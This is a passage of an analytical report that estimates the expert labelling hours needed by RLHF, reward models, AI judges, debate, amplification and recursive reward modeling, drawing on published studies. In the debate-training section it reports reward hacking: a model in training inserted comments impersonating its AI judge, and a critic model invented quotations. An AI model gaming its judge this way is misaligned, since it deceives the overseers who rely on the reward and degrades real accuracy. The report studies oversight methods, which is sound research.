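The saving in hours also depends on how long the selected comparisons take. A person can pick almost at random between two ways of writing "positive", but must read the comment to choose between "positive" and "neutral". If the selected comparisons took twice as long, a tenfold saving in labels would be a fivefold saving in hours.

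Judges would also have to be available throughout training. At 64 choices a round, 20,000 choices take about 313 rounds. If 64 people worked in parallel and each choice took 6 minutes, the judging would take 31 hours. If the judges were specialists who needed an hour per choice, it would take 13 days of round-the-clock work.

Selecting uncertain comparisons can still waste judgments. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with an example of three possible answers, one good and two bad. A method that favours unfamiliar answers may keep producing the two bad ones and comparing them with each other, which gives no information about how they compare with the good one.

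Li and Yan prove that one existing method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck in this way, for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with its settings. They solve this by comparing an answer from the current model with one from the previous version. The proofs cover a simplified problem with a fixed list of answers and no prompts, so they don't show how many labels a language model needs.

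### Diminishing returns

A reward model needs a minimum number of comparisons before it is useful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. At 6 minutes each, 2,000 comparisons would take 200 hours.

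Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the final result, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially. Larger reward models generally improved faster beyond the threshold, but they did not reach it much earlier. Gao and colleagues note that this last result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

Beyond the threshold, each further improvement takes many more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger reward model. They then used the trained models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and had the large model score the picks. The improvement over an average answer closely followed

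gain = a + b × √(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. The table applies this formula to three tenfold increases, the last of which goes beyond the experiment's range.

| Increase in comparisons | Extra hours at 6 minutes each | Improvement relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 30,000 | 2,700 | 1.00 |
| 30,000 to 300,000 | 27,000 | 0.89 |
| 300,000 to 3 million | 270,000 | 0.81 |

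The curve is so flat because training on preferences resembles picking the best item from a random sample. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. More comparisons make it possible to find the best answer in a larger sample, but each tenfold increase in sample size improves the best answer by less than the one before.

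The same curve held for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. However, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the data hardly distinguish the two. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts.

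These diminishing returns are consistent with DeepMind's tenfold saving. Aouad and colleagues assume in their theory that the pairs are chosen without any information about the quality of the answers, whereas DeepMind's system used earlier labels to choose the next pairs.

Rubrics may also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge model that applies explicit criteria. The model improved markedly as its training data grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, but gained little from further increases, up to 20,000. *CDRRM* attributes this to the criteria making the judge's task much simpler to learn.

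Developers can replace some paid judgments with votes from internet forums. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then trained the models further on datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human comparisons. Starting with the forum data improved results by more than 5% on many tests, and by more than 10% on some when human comparisons were scarce.

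The source of the votes mattered as well as their number. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange scored 62.8 on a test of chatbot users' preferences, while one trained on the same number from Reddit scored 55.1.

The benefit of more forum data depended on what the model had to judge. Models of every size got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers. Mainly the larger models improved on questions with a definite answer. Wang and colleagues found no clear trend on subjective preferences with either more data or larger models. They suggest that some of the subjective tests favoured longer or richer answers, while more training made their models less sensitive to style.

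### Why a reward model needs fresh labels

As the language model's answers move away from the ones people judged, training favours those that the reward model scores too highly. Gao and colleagues call the resulting loss of quality overoptimization. When the reward model picks the best of n answers, they found that true quality follows

R(d) = d × (α − β × d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the starting model's usual answers. The constant α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly overoptimization counteracts that rise. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.1, quality reaches 2.5 at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10.

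Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, so those methods do not avoid the problem.

In the 2022 experiments, more comparisons led to better results and less overoptimization. Gao and colleagues also trained language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one improved less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's scores and true quality was about the same. This is direct evidence that a larger model does not need more labels, but it comes from only two sizes, both far smaller than today's leading models.

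More intensive training does require more comparisons, even if the model's size stays the same. Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K exceeds the logarithm, the number of comparisons limits the gain. Raising that limit to match one more unit of K takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Picking the best of 8,192 answers instead of the best of 1,000 adds 2.1 units, which would take about eight times as many.

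*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers may not lead to the best model. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly will fit them best on the answers it trained on, and those answers become less relevant as the language model changes.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how much fresh labels help over four rounds of training, each with new simulated preferences on 1,000 prompts. Training on all the old and new comparisons together worked much better than the other ways of combining them. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

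With one comparison per prompt, the four rounds would take 4,000 comparisons, or 400 hours at 6 minutes each. The language model had only 410 million parameters, so a large model may need a different number of rounds.

### AI judges and debate training

Fresh labels are much cheaper if a language model supplies them, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In Constitutional AI, for example, a model judged harm by principles that researchers had written.

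An AI judge makes systematic mistakes, and the model in training can learn to exploit them. This reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate could reduce it. The study trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

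In ordinary RLAIF, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes are favourable, the reward is 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, who argues against the solution before the judge votes. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's, or 0.25 in this case. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results, except in a third version, where they trained on the answers directly.

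| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the correct answers, and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Without debate, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

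This stability matters most where nobody has the correct answers, because the developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, which made reward hacking set in faster. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. But the weakened judge was easily swayed, and when the solver couldn't reply, the critic routinely made up quotations.

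Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers add such restrictions. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

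Reward hacking began sooner when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed a single solution.

### The human labels that remain

AI judges can replace the human comparisons in training, but people still have to write the principles or instructions and check that the judges apply them correctly. Kenton and colleagues could measure their judges' accuracy because every problem had a known answer. For a legal opinion or a treatment plan, experts would have to provide the answers.

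A developer needs roughly 540 expert labels to estimate a judge's accuracy to within 3 percentage points, if the judge is right about 85% of the time. At an hour per label, that takes 540 hours. The number of labels needed does not grow with the amount of training data, but one check is not enough, because the model's answers change during training and the judge may become less reliable. Ten checks on new answers would take 5,400 hours.

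Expert time may also be more valuable for improving the judge's instructions than for labeling large amounts of data. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this in a project that sorts tutors' remarks into 29 kinds of teaching move. Six language models from different companies labeled 6,595 remarks using an early version of the experts' instructions. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark as

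D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(6),

where p is the share of models that chose a given label and the sum covers all the labels they chose. D is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels and 1 if each chooses a different one.

Two experts then helped improve the instructions in three ways. They edited a language model's proposed revisions, answered its questions about the disagreements, or labeled disputed remarks and explained their reasons. In the last two cases, a language model rewrote the instructions using the experts' input. To test each version, He and colleagues had the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks.

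| Version of the instructions | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Experts edited proposed revisions | 0.9 hours | 53.7% at best |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% at best |
| Experts labeled and explained 60 remarks each | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | – | 57.8% |

Less than six hours of expert time in total therefore produced better instructions for the models than six months of conventional work. Each expert estimated spending about 300 hours on the whole project, but that included much besides revising the instructions. The experts also knew the material well by the time they labeled the disputed remarks, so people new to the project would probably have needed longer.

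Evaluating the models required far more labels than improving the instructions. The experts labeled 120 disputed remarks for the instructions, while the evaluation used 4,032 remarks that both experts had labeled and agreed on. A project without such a collection would have to create one or accept a less precise estimate of the models' accuracy.

All three methods used cases on which the models disagreed, so the results do not show whether experts would have done as well with randomly chosen remarks. Selecting by disagreement can also miss mistakes that all the models share. Even on the ten labels with the least disagreement, the best instructions scored only 0.727 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

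### Tasks on which experts are unsure

Each of these experiments had an answer that was treated as correct. A large reward model supplied it in the simulations, and the debate study used the known solution to a mathematics problem. The tutoring experts discussed each remark to reach agreement, and came back later to the ones they could not settle. None of the experiments tested a task on which qualified people remain unsure, such as judging whether a new research plan is promising.

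The noise that Aouad and colleagues added was random, so their results do not cover mistakes that experts share.

DeepMind's way of choosing pairs would eventually stop requesting labels on questions that split experts evenly. All 100 networks should come to predict a 50% chance for each answer, so their predictions would differ little, and the system would move on to questions that more labels could settle. But the networks would also converge if the experts agreed on a wrong answer, and the system would then stop requesting the comparisons that might reveal the mistake.

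Asghari and colleagues expect answers to become too complex for people to compare directly. They suggest people could instead check an AI-written reason for preferring one answer, but they have not tested this with their method.

Selecting the hardest cases could also make each judgment slower. The tutoring experts took an average of 2.8 minutes to label and explain a disputed remark, but a specialist who does not know the answer may need hours of research. If a developer replaced 20,000 six-minute comparisons with 2,000 harder ones that took an hour each, the work would still take 2,000 hours.

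## The methods compared in expert hours

The totals so far for debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling are based on different tasks and different times per judgment, so they are little help in determining which method needs the fewest expert hours. A fair comparison requires estimating the hours each method would need for the same task.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 100,000 questions, and each question needs one decision about which of two outputs is better. Assume that one expert makes each human judgment and that there is no overhead. The expert hours required are then N × t / 60, where N is the number of human judgments and t is the number of minutes each one takes.

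### One job of 100,000 questions

The table covers two versions of the job, one in which experts compare chatbot answers, at 6 minutes per comparison, and one in which they compare pieces of professional work, at an hour per comparison. "Measured" means somebody counted or timed the input; "derived" means it follows from a theorem or from other inputs; and "assumed" means no study supports the particular number.

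| Method | Human judgments | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of every question, chatbot answers | 100,000 (assumed) | 6 (measured) | 10,000 |
| Direct comparison of every question, professional work | 100,000 (assumed) | 60 (measured) | 100,000 |
| Ordinary RLHF with a reward model, chatbot answers | 20,000 (measured with an AI judge) | 6 (measured) | 2,000 |
| Ordinary RLHF with a reward model, professional work | 20,000 (assumed) | 60 (measured) | 20,000 |
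| Debate, a person judges one disputed step every time | 100,000 (derived) | 6 (assumed) | 10,000 |
| Debate, a learned judge trained on human verdicts | 20,000 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) | 2,000 |
| Amplification | 24,000 (measured on toy tasks) | 10 (assumed) | 4,000 |
| Recursive reward modeling, four levels of 20,000 | 80,000 (derived from assumptions) | 6 (assumed) | 8,000 |

The 6-minute figure is the median for non-experts, the computer science students whom Dorkin and colleagues timed. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports a similar time, 419 seconds (about 7 minutes), for choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query.

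The figure of one hour per comparison comes from GDPval, in which professionals compared work from their own occupation. GDPval reports that a comparison took over an hour on average, and that graders took 109 minutes the first time they saw a task. At 109 minutes each, comparing all 100,000 outputs directly would take about 182,000 hours instead of 100,000.

The 20,000 labels come from the experiment in which Asghari and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. Nobody has shown that 20,000 human verdicts are enough to train a judge of debates. Amplification's 24,000 is the highest count among the five toy tasks, in which a program split up the questions. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more, so 4,000 hours is probably an underestimate. Leike and colleagues give no counts for recursive reward modeling, so the number of levels and the judgments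 per level are guesses.

These totals reflect two separate savings. A learned predictor cuts the number of human judgments from 100,000 to 20,000 in both ordinary RLHF and debate. Debate cuts the time per judgment, from an hour to 6 minutes in the professional version of the job. If people can compare the outputs in 6 minutes without debate, debate saves no time and ordinary RLHF ties for the lowest total.

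There is little evidence from practice to check the last four rows against. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight protocols in production. DeepSeek may be an exception, depending on what counts as a protocol, because it had experts score both proofs and a verifier's explanations when it trained its mathematics model.

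### Which inputs change the ranking

For professional work, debate with a learned judge needs the fewest expert hours (2,000), followed by amplification (4,000), recursive reward modeling (8,000), debate with a human judge (10,000), ordinary RLHF (20,000) and direct comparison of every question (100,000). The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | From | To | Effect on the ranking |
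|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to compare two outputs directly | 60 | 6 | Ordinary RLHF falls to 2,000 hours and ties for first |
| Minutes to judge a disputed step | 6 | 30 | Debate with a learned judge rises to 10,000 hours and drops to third |
| People per judgment, all methods | 1 | 3 | None, because every total triples |
| People per judgment, debate only | 1 | 3 | Debate with a learned judge rises to 6,000 hours and drops to second |
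| Labels needed to train each reward model or learned judge | 20,000 | 100,000 | Amplification comes first with 4,000 hours; debate with a learned judge needs 10,000 and recursive reward modeling 40,000 |
| Decompositions for amplification | 24,000 | 240,000 | Amplification rises to 40,000 hours and drops from second to fifth |
| Levels of recursive reward modeling | 4 | 6 | Recursive reward modeling rises to 12,000 hours and drops to fourth |

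The minutes per judgment affect the comparison most when they change for only one method. Debate with a learned judge loses its lead over amplification once judging a disputed step takes more than 12 minutes. It keeps its advantage over ordinary RLHF until judging the step takes as long as comparing the whole outputs.

Annotators' speeds vary widely even on the same kind of task. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words and rated them on six dimensions. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest annotator and 418 seconds for the slowest. At those speeds, 100,000 comparisons would take from 3,000 to 11,600 hours. The fastest annotator kept a steady pace, and the researchers saw no sign of rushing.

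The time also depends on what the developer asks evaluators to do. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators needed an average of 57 seconds of active work to judge how helpful a chatbot's response was. At that rate, judging all 100,000 questions would take about 1,600 hours, less than the 2,000 hours for debate with a learned judge. But explaining the judgment aloud afterwards took another 275 seconds, for a total of five and a half minutes.

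Detailed feedback can take much less extra time when the judge already has to read carefully. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, marking the good and bad passages in both answers took only 9% longer than choosing between them. The marks yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs for each pair of answers, most of them synthetic. A developer could therefore report 20,000 training pairs after judges had marked about 1,900 pairs of answers, which would take 243 hours. Training pairs built from the same answers overlap, so these are probably worth less than 20,000 separate comparisons.

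The number of labels is at least as uncertain. Asghari and colleagues reduced 200,000 labels to fewer than 20,000, but they note that the reported savings from earlier methods of choosing informative labels were only two- to fivefold. With those savings, a learned judge would need 40,000 to 100,000 verdicts. At 40,000, debate with a learned judge would take 4,000 hours, the same as amplification. At 100,000, the learned judge would save little or no expert time compared with having a person judge every debate.

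Theory does not supply a better number. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier work mostly analyses debates before a judge whom the debaters already know, which leaves out how many debates the models need to learn what the judge will accept. In their set-up, the models see only the judge's verdict on each question and never the correct answer. The researchers construct cases in which models that argue against each other cannot learn the task, while models that cooperate learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. For some tasks, then, 100,000 questions might be too few for debate, however little expert time each verdict takes.

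The estimate of 4,000 hours for amplification makes its advantage over ordinary RLHF look safer than it is. The estimate assumes 24,000 decompositions, the number used for toy tasks, at 10 minutes each. If professional work required five times as many, or 120,000, amplification would take 20,000 hours, as long as ordinary RLHF on the same kind of work.

### Unreliable verdicts and the number of experts

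Experts disagree often enough on professional work that a developer may want several per judgment. Two GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, then in a choice between two options

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71,

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues used three graders for each sample. With three samples per task and 220 tasks, each model required 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours at an hour each. The real total may be lower, because graders could rank several pieces of work at once. Even so, evaluating one model this carefully takes about as many expert hours as the table lists for training by debate with a learned judge.

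Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in debate than in ordinary training. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which a learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In standard online learning, where the learner sees an answer to each question, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes, plus a smaller term. If d is 10 and 5% of 20,000 verdicts are wrong, those 1,000 wrong verdicts could lead to about 10,000 mistakes. This is a worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most harm, but it weakens the usual argument for collecting more labels once each instead of checking existing ones.

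It is unclear how well a model can replace the human judge. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with GDPval's experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But in one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. A developer would have to test each model judge on questions with known answers, which takes more expert time.

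So far every judgment has counted as an expert one. If only the top level of recursive reward modeling needs specialists and other people can train the helpers, its expert hours fall from 8,000 to 2,000, the same as debate with a learned judge. If lay people can judge the disputed steps, debate needs no expert hours. These changes affect the ranking as much as any in the table, but whether non-experts can do the work depends on the subject. Most educated people can check a novel's grammar, but few can check one step of a drug trial's statistics.

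### A task ten times as long

Longer tasks affect each method's expert hours differently. The time needed for direct comparison can be estimated from GDPval, where graders took 109 minutes to review work that took an average of 404 minutes to produce, a ratio of 0.27. At that ratio, a one-hour comparison corresponds to about 3.7 hours of professional work. If the ratio stays the same for longer tasks, comparing two pieces of work that each took 37 hours would take 10 hours.

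The ratio is uncertain. Software recorded the review times, but the professionals reported their own production times, which other experts then checked. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median production time of 2.34 hours for GDPval's 220 public tasks, while Patwardhan and colleagues give 5 hours. If the shorter estimate is right, the ratio is roughly twice as high.

The table shows a favourable and an unfavourable case for the other methods. In the favourable case, each judgment takes as long as before. Debate then needs the same number of hours, and so does amplification if the longer task contains no new kinds of question. Recursive reward modeling needs two more levels for a task ten times as long, assuming each extra level lets people supervise work about three times as long. In the unfavourable case, each judgment takes ten times as long, and the number of judgments and levels stays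 the same.

| Method | Original task | Ten times longer, short judgments | Ten times longer, longer judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of every question | 100,000 | – | 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary RLHF with a reward model | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |
| Debate with a human judge | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Debate with a learned judge | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Amplification | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
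| Recursive reward modeling | 8,000 | 12,000 | 80,000 |

In the unfavourable case, debate with a learned judge still takes a tenth of the hours of ordinary RLHF, but that is as many hours as ordinary RLHF took on the original task. Debate would have postponed the growth in expert hours by one tenfold increase in length, but would not have stopped it.

Amplification could also take 40,000 hours if the longer task contained ten times as many kinds of question, because the predictor might then need 240,000 decompositions at the original 10 minutes each.

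### Where theorems and timings disagree

The favourable column is based on the theorems. In the simplest case that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, a debate needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the work is. Their later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, gives a bound on the bits a judge reads that grows with the logarithm of the work's length. A tenfold increase in length adds log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, so the total for a million-step computation would rise from 23 bits to about 26. If the judge's time rose in the same proportion, a 6-minute judgment would take just under 7 minutes and debate with a learned judge would need about 2,300 hours.

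Timed studies point towards the unfavourable column. People took seconds to compare video clips, minutes to compare chatbot answers and over an hour to compare professional work. Some of the tasks researchers collect are also getting longer. *Joules-to-GDP* describes 83 new professional tasks with a median of 4.0 hours and six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval. If review takes 0.27 times as long as the task, review time would rise from 38 to 65 minutes. However, the new tasks were meant to be more demanding, so they show what developers may want to measure rather than how long a typical training task has become.

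Both results can be true, because the theorems count what the judge must inspect, while the studies measure how long people take to inspect whole outputs. They conflict only if judging a step of a long task takes longer than judging a step of a short one. That is likely when the step depends on the rest of the work, but not when it is a fact that a person can look up.

The debate experiments with human judges did not vary the length of the work enough to settle this. A better test would have experts judge disputed steps from tasks that take 1, 10 and 100 hours, and record their accuracy and time. Assuming a judgment takes 6 minutes on the 1-hour tasks, debate with a learned judge would need under 4,500 expert hours on the 100-hour tasks if judging time rose by less than 50% with each tenfold increase in task length, and 200,000 if it rose tenfold each time.

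### Quality for a given amount of human time

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), by Buck Shlegeris, describes AI systems that take many actions, any of which a person could eventually understand, but only by spending more time than the developer can spare. Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification, thinks this is the more central case, and that much writing about scalable oversight leaves it out by focusing on AI systems whose work people could never understand.

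A commenter under his post gives the example of an AI that fixes a bug in a large program. A reviewer has to understand the relevant code and the AI's tests to decide whether the fix works and whether it adds a security flaw. The reviewer could probably do this well in a week, but nobody has a week for each fix when there are thousands.

A developer has to decide how much expert time to spend overseeing each action. With 10,000 expert hours for the reference job, experts can spend 6 minutes on each question if they judge all of them, or an hour on each if they judge one in ten. Shlegeris considers a method such as debate useful if it gives more reliable judgments for the same human time, or equally reliable ones for less, even if it doesn't let people judge anything they couldn't judge without it.

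GDPval shows what review time costs in practice. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals did, and graders preferred it 39% of the time. If an expert reviews the output and redoes the task whenever it is not good enough, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

where 4.5 minutes is the model's own time. That is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the work without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, the same procedure was slower than working alone. If AI assistance cut GPT-5's review from 109 to 20 minutes without making it less reliable, the work would go 1.5 times as fast.

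The same reasoning applies to training labels, where a developer can buy many quick judgments or a few careful ones. A yes-or-no label that is right with probability p carries

1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information if both answers are equally likely. A 6-minute label that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits, and a one-hour label that is right 95% of the time carries 0.71. An hour spent on ten quick labels therefore yields 1.9 bits, so the quick labels are the better buy. If they are right only 60% of the time, ten of them carry 0.29 bits and the careful label is better. The two are equal when the quick labels are right about 66% of the time.

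This calculation assumes independent errors. If quick judges share misconceptions, careful labels become worth their price sooner.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a similar division when they trained language models on yes-or-no classification tasks. The number of labels mattered most in some cases, and their quality in others. In intermediate cases, combining cheap and expensive labels gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than using either kind alone.

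Shlegeris thinks the balance could move towards expensive labels. If larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train them may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much longer on each. In the reference job, if a model needed 2,000 labels instead of 20,000, experts could spend ten hours on each label and still use the same 20,000 hours as ordinary RLHF. This would offset the whole tenfold increase in task length. It is still unknown whether models do become that much more efficient, and he calls for research on it.

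Slow labels also cause a problem that Shlegeris calls latency, because training that continually updates a model works worse when the labels arrive late. If each judgment takes ten hours, the 313 rounds of the efficient method would take about 130 days, even with 64 experts working in parallel around the clock.

For tasks that experts could judge if they had long enough, a developer can use Shlegeris's argument to test methods that need fewer expert hours, such as debate or amplification. Experts judge 200 outputs without a time limit, and the developer compares their conclusions with the method's results. If each output takes ten hours, the test takes 2,000 expert hours. His own comparison is with research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Researchers can write new jailbreaks, but each takes too long for them to produce a fresh set every time the model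 changes.

### Work that more hours cannot settle

Shlegeris accepts that some actions are so subtle that overseeing one would cost more than an AI project's whole budget, so in practice the project could not judge them. He doubts that the first transformative AI systems will take many such actions, because he does not expect those systems to be much smarter than people.

The size of the market for expert work puts a rough limit on how many hours a developer could buy. The central estimate for Mercor's contractors in 2026 was 7.7 million hours a year. If a developer bought all of them for the reference job, experts could spend 77 hours on each of 100,000 questions. At GDPval's ratio of 0.27 hours of review per hour of work, that is enough to review work that took 285 hours, or about seven working weeks. The longest GDPval task took 605 hours, so reviewing it would take about 163 hours, more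 than the 77 available. If the developer instead trained a reward model on 20,000 labels, experts could spend 385 hours on each, which would be enough for that review.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* takes the more pessimistic view that all the available human labor will be insufficient for robust alignment. The post argues for models that learn more from each label and probably for different kinds of AI system. It also suggests that people judge a system's safety both with and without AI help, and that the developer deploy it only if both assessments are favourable. This would add to the hours required, since the assessment without help would take as long as direct judgment does now.

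Some judgments depend on evidence that does not exist yet. In the public transport example from Christiano and colleagues, new data on long-term results would arrive only after ten years. Leike and colleagues mention a similar case, the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. Experts can spend more hours on a forecast, and amplification can divide it into smaller questions, but neither shows whether the forecast was right.

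Obfuscated arguments are a different obstacle, because they already contain a mistake that neither debater can find. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate papers, commented on Shlegeris's post that the 2023 theorem is the purest quantitative case and that other difficulties return with obfuscated arguments. A judge who checks random steps in such an argument might need a million checks to find one mistake. At 6 minutes per check, a single question would take 100,000 hours, as many as direct comparison needs for the entire professional version of the job.
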